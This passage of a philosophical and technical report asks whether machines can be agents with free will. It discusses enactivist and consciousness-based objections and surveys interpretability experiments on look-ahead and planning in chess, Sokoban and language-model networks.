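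Mossio and colleagues also concede to Rosen that life is not computable in one strict sense. Rosen held that a model, unlike a simulation, must have the same pattern of causes as the thing it models. A computer running three programs in a ring does not produce its own processor, so by this standard it doesn't model life. Mossio and colleagues add that a complete model of an organism might be impossible for other reasons, such as chaotic processes that step-by-step computation cannot follow closely.

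Rosen's argument is right only about hardware. Today's computers do not build themselves, and no software changes that. But this doesn't show that a machine could never do so. A colony of robots that mined ore, made chips and assembled new robots would seem to close Rosen's loop, and it would still consist of machines.

### Agents with something at stake

Among philosophers, enactivists make the most use of such ideas. They hold that minds arise from the activity by which a living body keeps itself going in its surroundings. However, Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, points out that enactivists cannot accept two assumptions in Rosen's argument against computability, namely that living systems do not change over time and that they are independent of what they are made of.

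Enactivists define agency without relying on Rosen's theorem. In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent must meet three conditions. It must distinguish itself from its surroundings by its own activity (individuality), as a cell does when it builds its membrane. It must itself regulate its exchanges with those surroundings (asymmetry), as a gliding bird does and a falling leaf doesn't. It must also regulate them by a standard of its own, so that it can succeed or fail (normativity). A cell gets that standard from the need to stay alive.

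A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. The delivery robot arguably meets the second, since it steers itself. But it does not meet the other two, because a factory made the casing that separates it from the street, and its engineer set the standard by which a long trip counts as a failure. The robot is not harmed if the customer's parcel arrives late.

Formosa and colleagues, who draw on the enactive approach, think basic agency does not require consciousness, since a bacterium has it without being aware of anything. They therefore leave open whether an artificial system could one day be an agent without being conscious.

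In 2024 Johannes Jaeger and colleagues argued that organisms can pick out what is relevant in their world because they have to keep themselves alive. In their view, an algorithm solves a problem that someone has already specified, but an organism must first work out what matters, since nobody has listed the possibilities. They concluded that agency and cognition are not fundamentally a matter of computation.

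The argument works well against the delivery robot. An engineer decided that rain and closing times were relevant, and if a fallen tree blocks the road to the ferry, the forward model may have no way to represent it. Language-model agents are a harder case for the argument. A coding agent may notice that an expired licence explains why a program won't start, although nobody told it to look at licences. Jaeger could answer that the model learned its sense of relevance from people's writing. But people also learn from others what to pay attention to. His answer would also change the objection from whether a computer could have a sense of relevance to where that sense comes from.

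In *Free Agents* (2023), the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell traces the evolution of agency from the earliest forms of life. He argues that living things became able to act for reasons of their own, and that human free will is an elaborate form of this ability. For Mitchell, these reasons belong to the whole organism and can't be reduced to what its parts do. List also places free will at the level of the agent, but doesn't think that only living things could have it.

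### A library that talks

In 2024, Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied the enactive conditions to language models and concluded that a model such as ChatGPT is not an autonomous agent. It is not a product of its own activity, and its activity hardly affects it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It only partly meets the asymmetry condition, because it does not itself start and sustain its interactions with the world.

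They therefore called it a linguistic automaton, or a "library-that-talks". It can carry out tasks that have a purposeful structure without having a purpose of its own. Like a library, it contains arguments and plans that people once made, but it can also combine them to answer a question. Barandiaran and Almendros thought that working with such a model can still change a person's own agency, because the model helps form her intentions as well as carry them out. For example, someone who accepts its ending for a half-written sentence may find it hard to say whether she had meant that all along.

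The description suits a chatbot better than a system that works on a piece of software for hours. Such a system keeps its interaction going by itself, so it comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition. But it still doesn't produce itself or have anything at stake, so the objections about individuality and normativity apply to it as strongly as to the chatbot.

### Farnsworth's free-will machine

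Keith Farnsworth, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, agrees that robots lack something organisms have, but he does not think being alive is enough for free will. In *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017), he argues that free will requires a self that does the choosing, more than one possible option, and an internal way of choosing that is not merely random.

A system can have a self only if it is a "Kantian whole", in which each part exists only because the whole does. Farnsworth's example is an autocatalytic set, a group of molecules that make one another out of food from the surroundings. In the simplest case, molecule X speeds up the reaction that makes Y, and Y speeds up the reaction that makes X. If either disappears, the other soon does too. Matter and energy flow through such a system, but the organisation that controls them is closed.

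A Mars rover fails this test. It carries its own power supply and can drive without help, but people gathered its materials, assembled it and programmed its goals. Farnsworth regards it as an extension of its makers, like a sophisticated hammer. The rover and its design team together seem to pass the test.

A fairly simple computer could do the choosing itself, and Farnsworth sketches one in three parts. The first represents the agent in its present surroundings and lists the responses it could make. The second predicts the future each response would lead to. The third picks the future that best serves the agent's "master function", which for an organism is lifetime reproductive success. Farnsworth suspects that this is too much computation for a single cell, but he says that consciousness does not seem to be necessary.

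He also describes a deeper kind of free will, which requires at least two levels of choices and goals. A bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar has one level. It would have two if it could also adjust the settings that control its swimming, according to its own plan. This resembles Frankfurt's idea that a person can want to be moved by one desire rather than another, but here the levels can be counted, and some kinds of agent can have more than others.

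The delivery robot already has a version of all three parts of the machine, although it does not model itself. By Farnsworth's standard, it mainly lacks a master function that it generated internally. But he admits that the levels must end somewhere. No agent, including a human being, chose its highest goal, which came from chance, natural selection or design. If natural selection can supply a woman's highest goal without making her a tool, he needs to explain why an engineer can't do the same for a robot.

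Farnsworth's explanation is that organisms construct themselves. He uses this idea to answer the philosopher Galen Strawson's "Basic Argument" that nobody can be ultimately responsible for what they do, because they would have to be the cause of themselves. Self-construction doesn't seem to meet that demand, since a cell builds itself according to genes it inherited and did not create. Farnsworth even grants in passing that material self-construction may not be essential to self-determination. If so, it is hard to see why being built in a factory should count so heavily against the rover.

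### Why need should matter to choice

Self-maintenance explains well how things can be good or bad for a system. Sugar is good for a bacterium whether or not anyone thinks so, whereas a short trip is good for the delivery robot only in the sense that its program ranks it highly. The account of deliberation does not remove this difference.

It is less clear what the difference has to do with choosing. An oak maintains itself for centuries without comparing two courses of action, while a hunger striker compares them carefully and acts against what her body needs. Her need for food explains why the strike is a sacrifice, but she judges its success by a political standard. Enactivists can say that people also strive to maintain the ways of life they develop, and that her identity as a campaigner is one of these. That is plausible, but what has to be maintained is then no longer a metabolism,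 which weakens the case against computers.

Being alive also can't explain the difference between the two signatures on the rental contract, because the sleepwalker's cells were repairing themselves just as the woman's were. Life could still be necessary for agency, but something else must distinguish a free action from an unfree one.

Engineers can give machines at least some needs. In the 2000s, researchers in Bristol built the EcoBots, robots that got their electricity from microbes digesting food such as dead flies. Engineers could also make the delivery robot pay for its own electricity and repairs out of its fees and shut down for good when the money ran out, so that a late parcel would threaten its existence. A language-model agent could rent its own server on the same terms.

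An enactivist will answer that these systems still don't produce themselves, and that they try to keep operating only because someone programmed or trained them to. That is true of these examples. But if the robot replaced all its own parts over the years, it would come much closer to meeting the enactive conditions, and it would still decide to take the ferry in the same way, by comparing 20, 14 and 13 minutes. Someone who denied that the earlier decision was a choice would have to explain why the later one is.

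### Choice paralysis

Other critics think machines lack the conscious experience that agency requires. MacBride (2023) uses this idea against List's three conditions for free will in *Choice Paralysis*, a master's thesis at Georgia State University. Like Keshet's objection about intrinsic intentionality, the argument depends on what a system's thoughts mean to the system itself.

The argument starts from the fact that the same words and behaviour can fit more than one meaning. Someone who says "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond" may want a copy of the desk that stood there, or may want to go to the pond and build one. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and nothing the linguist observes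 will settle which.

The person who wants the desk, however, usually knows what she means. MacBride explains this with phenomenal intentionality theory, which David Pitt, Terence Horgan and George Graham have defended. According to this theory, what it is like to think a thought determines its content. Pitt argues that there is no gap between how an experience seems and how it is. An after-image that looks orange is orange, and in the same way a thought has the content that it seems to have to the person thinking it. (She may still form false beliefs about it later.)

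List describes agents from the outside and leaves experience out of his account. MacBride infers that the beliefs and desires of List's agents have no determinate content. But an agent has to work out which option best fits its beliefs and desires. If it isn't settled what those beliefs and desires are about, the agent can't do this and would be stuck in "choice paralysis".

The main example comes from Jean-Paul Sartre. During the war, one of his students could not decide whether to join the Free French and avenge his brother or stay with his grieving mother. MacBride calls the student Pierre. When Pierre thinks "I love my mother", he knows what this means because he knows what it is like to look after her. He has never killed anyone, but he has put down a sick pet and lost a brother. According to the argument, without any such experience the words would not help him decide.

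One step in this argument is mistaken as it stands, because describing agents from the outside does not deprive them of their inner lives, just as a dentist who describes a toothache without feeling it does not remove the patient's pain. MacBride can repair the step by applying it to a system that really has no conscious experience. List's conditions would allow such a system to have free will, which leaves the question of whether it would be paralysed.

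The delivery robot suggests that indeterminate meaning would not leave a system unable to select between options. There may be no fact about whether its internal label "ferry" refers to the boat, the crossing or the quay, but the label sends the robot to the right place on all three readings. Likewise, a fox that catches a rabbit has caught all the rabbit's parts, however we describe what it was after. An agent needs contents definite enough to tell its options apart, which is less than Quine's linguist required. The robot may only select and not really choose, but that claim needs another argument, because the robot can still select the ferry every wet morning.

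The argument also depends on a disputed theory of meaning. Fred Dretske and Michael Tye have defended the rival view that causal relations between a mental state and the world determine what the state represents. MacBride objects that one rabbit can cause indefinitely many different thoughts. This is a serious problem for the rival view, but it isn't obvious that experience determines meaning any better. People would have to be able to tell the experience of thinking "rabbit" from that of thinking "rabbit stage", and the thesis relies on readers to do this by introspection.

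Pierre's case better supports the claim that experience probably plays a large part in how people weigh their options. He draws on his memories of caring for his mother and losing his brother to judge how much each option would matter to him, and someone who had never felt anything would have to evaluate the options in another way. But the case doesn't show that weighing options requires experience.

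### Causes that exist for themselves

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues connected consciousness with free will more directly in a 2022 essay. They relied on Tononi's integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately.

Two switches can roughly illustrate this. If the first switch controls the second but the second has no effect on the first, one can cut the system in two by blocking influence from the second to the first without changing anything, so its integrated information is zero. If each switch copies the other's last position, blocking either direction makes a difference, so the pair has some integrated information. Integrated information depends on how the physical parts affect one another, whatever program they run.

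Tononi and his colleagues held that only a system of this kind exists for itself, and not merely for an observer. They added that only what truly exists can cause anything. On this view, a conscious woman who decides to sign a contract has real alternatives, and she, rather than her neurons, causes her signature. The components of an ordinary digital computer affect one another in small groups and mostly in one direction, so the computer contains no large whole that exists for itself. It would therefore decide nothing, even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.

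If the theory is right, much of what compatibilists say about machines is irrelevant. But the theory also makes agency depend on hardware, which many people will find hard to accept. Suppose the same program controls two delivery robots, one with ordinary chips and one with chips wired like a brain. Both compare the same routes and take the ferry for the same reason. On this theory, one of them may be a real cause of its trip while the other is not. The theory therefore does not rule out agency in all machines.

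In 2014, Aaronson raised a well-known objection to integrated information as a measure of consciousness. He showed that a large, regular grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain, although it does nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted the result and said that such a grid would be conscious. Anyone who finds that incredible has a reason to doubt that integrated information measures consciousness, and an even stronger reason not to use it to determine which things can be causes.

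List considers consciousness neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. The mainstream approach also treats the two as separate, though he mentions the work of Tononi and his colleagues as an exception. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but experiences nothing, could meet his three conditions for free will. A passive "experience machine" could have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. He also distinguishes free will from the experience of it, since one might have the experience even if free will were an illusion.

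These examples show that the two concepts are different, but not that the two things can exist separately in reality. People could once imagine water without hydrogen, and Tononi can likewise accept that zombies are imaginable, because his claim is about what exists. List accepts that free agents in the living world may all be conscious. He says a necessary connection would follow if someone showed that intentional agency itself requires consciousness, but he prefers to define each concept without such assumptions. That is a sensible method, but it leaves the question open. The two signatures don't settle it either, because the woman was both awake and able to compare the terms, and her neighbour was neither.

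Consciousness may also matter for responsibility. On the standard view, which Formosa and colleagues take from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, responsibility requires rational deliberation and a grasp of morality, and both depend on consciousness. Formosa and colleagues doubt this, and think a future system without consciousness might achieve a limited form of moral agency, although no one could wrong it.

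### What people say about robots

Eddy Nahmias, who supervised MacBride's thesis, has studied how people without training in philosophy think about this. In a 2020 study by Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall, participants read descriptions of humanoid robots and judged whether the robots had free will, could be responsible for their actions, and could reason, have sensations and feel emotions. Participants who attributed conscious emotions to the robots were more willing to attribute free will and responsibility to them. One explanation is that people think a free agent must care about what happens, and that caring involves feeling.

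The result is awkward for List, because he says that his conditions capture a commonsense understanding of free will, and they don't mention feelings. He also cites 2024 research suggesting that the public generally doesn't believe AI systems have free will. He could reply that people know only conscious agents and so expect agency and consciousness to go together, just as someone who had seen only white swans would expect the next one to be white.

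A link between two judgements also doesn't show that one leads to the other. Participants who pictured the robots as very like humans may have said yes to both questions for that reason. Experimenters would have better evidence if they described two robots that reasoned and acted identically, stated that only one had feelings, and found that people called only that one free. Even then, the result would be about people's concept of free will, not about whether a robot feels anything or would need to feel anything to be free. Such studies are still useful for checking whether a philosopher's definition of "free will" differs from what everyone else means by it, which matters if courts and companies are going to use the term.

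## Whether trained networks look ahead

We know the delivery robot has a forward model because an engineer wrote it, but no one writes a forward model into a chess network or a language model. If training has produced one, it is spread over millions or billions of weights, and good play or good prose doesn't prove that it is there. But researchers can record every number a network computes and change any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a rat's brain.

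### Reading information out and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. Unlike the weights, they change from one input to the next. Researchers can train probes to read information from activations, as Rajcic and Søgaard tried to do with weights.

Suppose a trained network chose the delivery robot's route, and researchers wanted to know whether its activations carry a prediction that the ferry will be late. They would run the network on a few thousand recorded mornings and train a probe that computes

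score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the probe's own list of weights, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Training adjusts w and b until the score is high for mornings when the ferry was late and low for the others. The researchers then test the probe on new mornings.

A probe may do well because it computes the answer itself. If the input mentions fog, and fog delays the ferry, the probe can learn that connection even if the network hasn't. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and count only how much better the original probe does.

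Even then, the network may not use the information. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the child doesn't use her bones to work out how old she is. Hanna and Ameisen's *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read several later numbers from the model's activations, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

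To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, such as a clear morning and a foggy one. They copy the activations from one place in the foggy run into the same place in the clear run and let the calculation continue. If the network now picks the tunnel instead of the ferry, the copied activations made a difference to the choice. This is close to List's test for a difference-making cause, except that the researchers actually carry out the counterfactual. They should also patch other places and try random changes of the same size, because enough damage changes almost any network's behavior.

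### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally uses ordinary code to search through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. Given a position, the network computes a probability for every legal move in a single pass, and it still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

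The test used about 22,500 chess puzzles, selected from 900,000 with a single winning move because the network solved them and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should contain information about the rook's later move while the network is still choosing the knight's move.

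For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker version's. They then copied the activations of one square at a time from the network's run on the altered position into its run on the original. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example, counting Black's reply as the second) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average in the tenth layer, enough to bring a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, lowered them by only 0.55 on average.

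They also found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that each control how much information passes from one square to another. Setting the one for those two squares in this component to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also read out the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

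This is strong evidence that the network anticipates, at least in difficult positions that it gets right. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. This isn't yet evidence of deliberation, because a network could represent two sequences without choosing between them by how well each turns out.

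In some positions, the look-ahead works but the network plays another move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if its calculation had stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. Patching and probes showed the usual signs of look-ahead. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

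The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move the network had preferred. The network's move in these cases therefore did not come from comparing its own estimates of the two outcomes.

### Plans in a Sokoban player

Leela's network learned to match the moves that an explicit search favoured, so it may only have learned to imitate a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that had no planner to imitate. The network learned Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small board and a careless push can make the level impossible to solve. The training was model-free, so the network was given no forward model. It runs its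 calculation three times before each move and carries its activations over from one move to the next.

Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict two things about every square: the side, if any, from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction, if any, in which the player will next push a box off it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the board itself. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

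The researchers then used the probes' weights to write plans into the network. If w is the list of weights with which a probe recognises the answer "from the left", adding it to a square's activations should make the network represent that answer:

new activations = old activations + w

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. In the network's last layer, they added "never" to the squares on the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. The player then took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% when they added random lists of similar size. When they repeated the test with routes for boxes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5%. Together, the results leave little doubt that the network acts on these plans.

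When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start of a level, the planned routes that the probes read out became more accurate as the calculation went on. During training, the network began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the stage when the probes became able to read its plans.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is thinner. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a longer route replaces a direct one because the direct route is blocked. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism that would explain this. In the Sokoban network it analyses, particular groups of activations store future moves, and the weights that connect them encode how each move changes a position. These weights are part of a forward model that nobody built in. The network extends routes forwards from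 the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, and another route can take its place.

These networks come closer to deliberation, as this report defines it, than any others discussed here. They build up possible routes, reject some because of where they lead, and act on those that remain. It is less clear that they weigh two open routes against each other. A search that spreads outwards one step at a time will complete the shorter route first, so the network could choose shorter routes without comparing their lengths.

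### Later words in a language model

A language model only has to produce the next token, but preparing for later ones might help it write well. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict several tokens ahead from the activations at a single token. For GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights, their guesses matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time at some layers.

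Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, gave two possible explanations for such a result. A model might compute something now only because it will help later, which they call pre-caching. Or what it computes to predict the next token might also happen to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. For example, registering that a story is set in a hospital makes "nurse" more likely as the next word and "ward" more likely five words later, even if the model does nothing to prepare for "ward".

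To separate the two, they trained models without rewarding earlier calculations for improving later predictions. If such a model predicts text nearly as well as an ordinary one, the ordinary one cannot be doing much pre-caching. They found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and more in larger models. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports a related test on Google's Gemma 2. The parts of the model's activations most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to predictions of later tokens than the parts that directly helped predict the next token. Most apparent foresight in ordinary text therefore seems to be breadcrumbs.

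Ordinary text, however, rarely requires a writer to settle a word far in advance. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial tasks and measured how much information their internal calculations carried about later output. When the task was to produce strings that obeyed a grammar, the calculations mainly concerned the next few tokens. When it was to find a path, they also carried a good deal of information about much later tokens. The best place to look for planning in a language model is therefore a task that is hard to do well without it, such as writing rhyming verse.

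### Rhymes settled in advance

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

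When the researchers suppressed these two features and added one for "green", the last word of the line changed only if they did so at the line break. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, summarises a further test on 25 poems, in which the added word ended the line in 70% of cases. He also notes that Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems. Either their tools missed some of these features, or the model often produces rhymes without planning them.

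Jacopin looked for the same mechanism in four small open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights, and did not find it. When he added a feature for a rhyme word at the line break, the new line began with that word in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end did not change. He then replaced everything the model had computed at the line break with what it had computed there for a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He treats this as a limit on how far the finding generalises rather than a refutation of it, which is fair, since his models were far smaller and his tools coarser.

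*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested larger open models from three families and shows why probes are not enough. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe at the first word of the new line. The rhyme word was about eight tokens away, and in ordinary text a probe could not predict that far ahead any better than word frequencies alone. Someone using only probes might have concluded that all three models plan.

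The researchers next patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme:

| Model | Can a probe read the rhyme at the line break? | Does patching the line break change the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes | Yes, in up to 63% of lines |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | Hardly ever |

In Qwen and Llama, the rhyme changed only when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line. These models apparently look back to that word when they produce the rhyme, and don't use the information the probe read at the line break. In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break about halfway through the layers, and five components account for about 90% of the effect. The figure of 63% comes from only five pairs of poems and varied a lot between them, but the contrast with the other two models is clear. Size alone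 can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

Even Gemma's result doesn't show that the model had a plan. The patch may have transferred only the sound that the line has to end on, not a chosen word, and a poet who knows that she needs a rhyme for "fright" hasn't yet planned her line. Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model is planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it both to produce that word and to write something beforehand that leads up to it.

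They found both in a very short task. A model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and the right choice is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, reliably chose "an". It contained features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it more likely.

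The researchers found little of this in couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme, and in the largest models about 40% of the new lines ended on the intended sound. But the words before the rhyme suited it no better than those in the original lines. When the researchers removed the last word from both the new and original lines, the model was equally likely to complete either with the new rhyme. So these models mostly carry a rhyme forward without choosing the earlier words to fit it, whereas Lindsey and colleagues reported that the wording of Claude's line changed to fit the new word.

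None of these experiments examined the inside of a reasoning model while it wrote a long chain of thought, and the strongest systems of 2026 are far more capable than the models tested. Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason to expect more planning after reinforcement learning. When a model learns from existing text, the text supplies the right "an" even if the model would have got it wrong. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so it benefits more from planning ahead. This is plausible but untested. A reasoning model can also write its plan down, so it might have less need to keep one in its activations.

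### The option a model turns down

A rhyme that a model goes on to use can't show that the model considered alternatives. In Claude's couplet, "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, but nobody showed that Claude chose between them by comparing the lines they would lead to. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues addressed the question of alternatives more directly. According to Sion, they found that their models' internal states preserve information about correct continuations that the models did not use.

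Sion distinguishes claims about content (whether a model has information about a possible future), process (how it arrived at that information) and guidance (whether the information influences its choice). His own experiments test only claims about content. He gave a language model the rules of a small artificial world, in which actions A and B each lead through a series of states to a reward, and the model had to answer with a single letter. He tested whether its activations just before the answer revealed the second state on the branch it was about to reject.

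The experiment needed a model that could do the task. Three models failed the screening, scoring between 55% and 61% where guessing would give 50%. Google's Gemma-4-31B got all 60 two-step decisions right and 48 of 60 four-step ones. Sion also had to give up his first target for the probe, the final state of the rejected branch, because it always had the smallest reward in the text and a probe could have identified it by picking the lowest number.

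He fixed the probe and the success criteria in advance, then tested the probe once on data he had kept sealed. To succeed on a pair of related worlds, the probe had to pick the right state out of six in both, which random guessing would do about 2.8% of the time. It succeeded on 2.0% of the 293 pairs, and the experiment failed by his criteria. A simple comparison method, which used seven features of the text and the model's answer but traced no paths, succeeded on 19.5%.

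The probe's results do not show that Gemma had no information about the rejected branch. Sion checked the probe afterwards and found that it could not reliably identify even states whose names were printed next to the chosen action. The names were arbitrary labels, and the probe represented them with general-purpose codes that ignored the surrounding text.

When he represented each name by the activations at the point where the model read it, the probe got up to 69% of the pairs right. But this result was no more informative, because each world had only two states at the second step, one on each branch, and a probe that identified the chosen one could find the other by elimination. A control that did this got about 82% of the pairs right.

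Sion then designed pairs of matched worlds to rule out elimination. The rejected branch now forks, with one path leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the two paths swap roles between the worlds. The chosen branch, the correct answer and the list of names stay the same. He also placed the swapped rules late in the text, so that the model's activations for the names were bit-for-bit identical in both worlds. A decoder that sees only the names and the answer must therefore make the same guess in both worlds. That guess is right in at most one, so the decoder can't score above 0.5.

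The probe scored 0.521. A probe with no information about which path continued would score at least this well about 18% of the time (p = 0.18), so the score is no real evidence that it had any. The probe itself worked this time. It identified the first state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with an accuracy of 0.886, and it identified which path continued on that branch with an accuracy of 0.756.

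This second result is more informative than the first, but it doesn't show that information about the rejected branch is absent either. It comes from one model, one kind of probe and one place in the network, and Sion treats it as exploratory. If the true score were about 0.52, a further test with 600 groups of worlds would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting the difference, so he did not run one. And when the swapped rules came before the names in the text, the probe scored 0.703. So Gemma does contain some information about the rejected branch under some conditions, though nobody knows how it got there or whether it affects the answer.

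The model may also be able to do the task without examining the branch it rejects. It could find the highest reward in the text and trace the rules back to A or B, much as a person can solve a maze by working back from the exit without exploring the dead ends. For the same reason, decoding the rejected branch from the activations would not show that the model had simulated it forwards.

### Whether capable agents must contain a model

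Some of this searching seems unnecessary. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its surroundings, which someone could recover from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes that the agent observes all of its surroundings, that fixed probabilities govern what each action leads to, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent succeeds nearly as often as the best possible agent would at every goal up to a certain length, where longer goals are sequences of shorter ones. The error in the recovered model's probabilities then has a limit, which shrinks as the agent gets closer to the best possible success rate and as the goals it can handle get longer. An agent that is good only at one-step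 goals need not contain such a model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

The delivery robot can illustrate how someone could recover the model. Suppose that before the next 100 crossings, the robot must press a button to choose which of two results it has to achieve. Red means the ferry sails on time at most k times, and blue means it sails on time more than k times. If the ferry's chance of sailing on time is 0.75, a good robot will press blue when k is 50 and red when k is 90. By trying different values of k, an observer can find where the robot switches, which will be close to 75, and so learn what probability its choices reflect. A slightly careless robot may switch a few crossings too early or too late, because the two results are almost equally likely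 around that point. With a longer series of crossings, the same carelessness causes a smaller error in the probability.

The theorem is impressive, but it proves less about agency than its title suggests. It shows that an observer can work out the probabilities from what the agent would choose, even if the agent looks up every choice in an enormous table. On McCarthy's account, such a table has no options. The theorem doesn't show that any part of the agent works as a forward model, or that the agent runs one when it chooses. It also applies only to agents that do nearly as well as possible on every goal in a very large class, and nobody has shown that any current system does this.

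### Which systems anticipate and which compare

Leela's network and the Sokoban players are anticipatory systems because their moves depend on internal representations of later moves. Experimenters confirmed this dependence by changing the representations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku and the largest Qwen-3 model, a representation of a later word affected earlier words, so these models anticipate too, at least in some couplets and in the choice between "a" and "an". Gemma-3-27B carries a rhyme forward, but nobody has shown that it prepares the rest of the line.

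The evidence that networks compare possible futures is much weaker. The Sokoban players discard routes that don't work, which is at least a simple form of comparison, and Cruz's results suggest that Leela's network represents several lines of play. No experiment described here shows a language model choosing between two futures by comparing how good they are.

Changing the predicted value of one option at a time could settle whether a trained network compares its options. Suppose a network controls the delivery robot, and researchers have found where it represents the expected time for each route, 13 minutes for the ferry and 14 for the tunnel. They gradually raise the ferry's figure inside the network, leaving the weather report and everything else unchanged. If the network compares the routes, it should switch to the tunnel once the ferry's figure passes 14. The researchers then set the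 tunnel's figure to 18 and raise the ferry's from 13 again. A network that compares the routes should now stay with the ferry until the ferry's figure passes 18. A network that has only learned to avoid the ferry when its expected time exceeds 14 minutes would switch at 14 both times.

Researchers could run the same test on a language-model agent choosing between two flats, provided they change its internal estimates and not the text it reads. They would first have to find separate estimates for the two flats, and Sion's experiments show how difficult it is to find one for the option the model rejects.

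## Whether a system's goals and reasoning settle what it does

Every account on which a machine can control its actions requires its goals or reasons to produce those actions. The delivery robot meets this requirement easily, because an engineer wrote the code that turns its goal into a choice of route. In a language-model agent, the goal is usually a sentence in the prompt, and the reasoning is text that the model writes. Either could be present without affecting what the agent does.

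Suppose the agent with authority to rent a flat writes that the £900 flat is cheap and allows dogs, and then signs for it. An experimenter can again change one thing at a time and rerun the agent to find out what settled the choice. She might change the user's goal from a cheap flat to a quiet one, reverse the order of the listings, or replace the agent's written reasoning and let it choose after that.

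| What she changes | If the goal controls the choice | If a surface cue controls it | If the agent added its reasoning after choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's goal | The choice changes to suit the new goal | The choice stays the same | Could go either way |
| An irrelevant cue, such as the order of the flats | The choice stays the same | The choice changes | Could go either way |
| The written reasoning | Could go either way | Could go either way | The choice stays the same |

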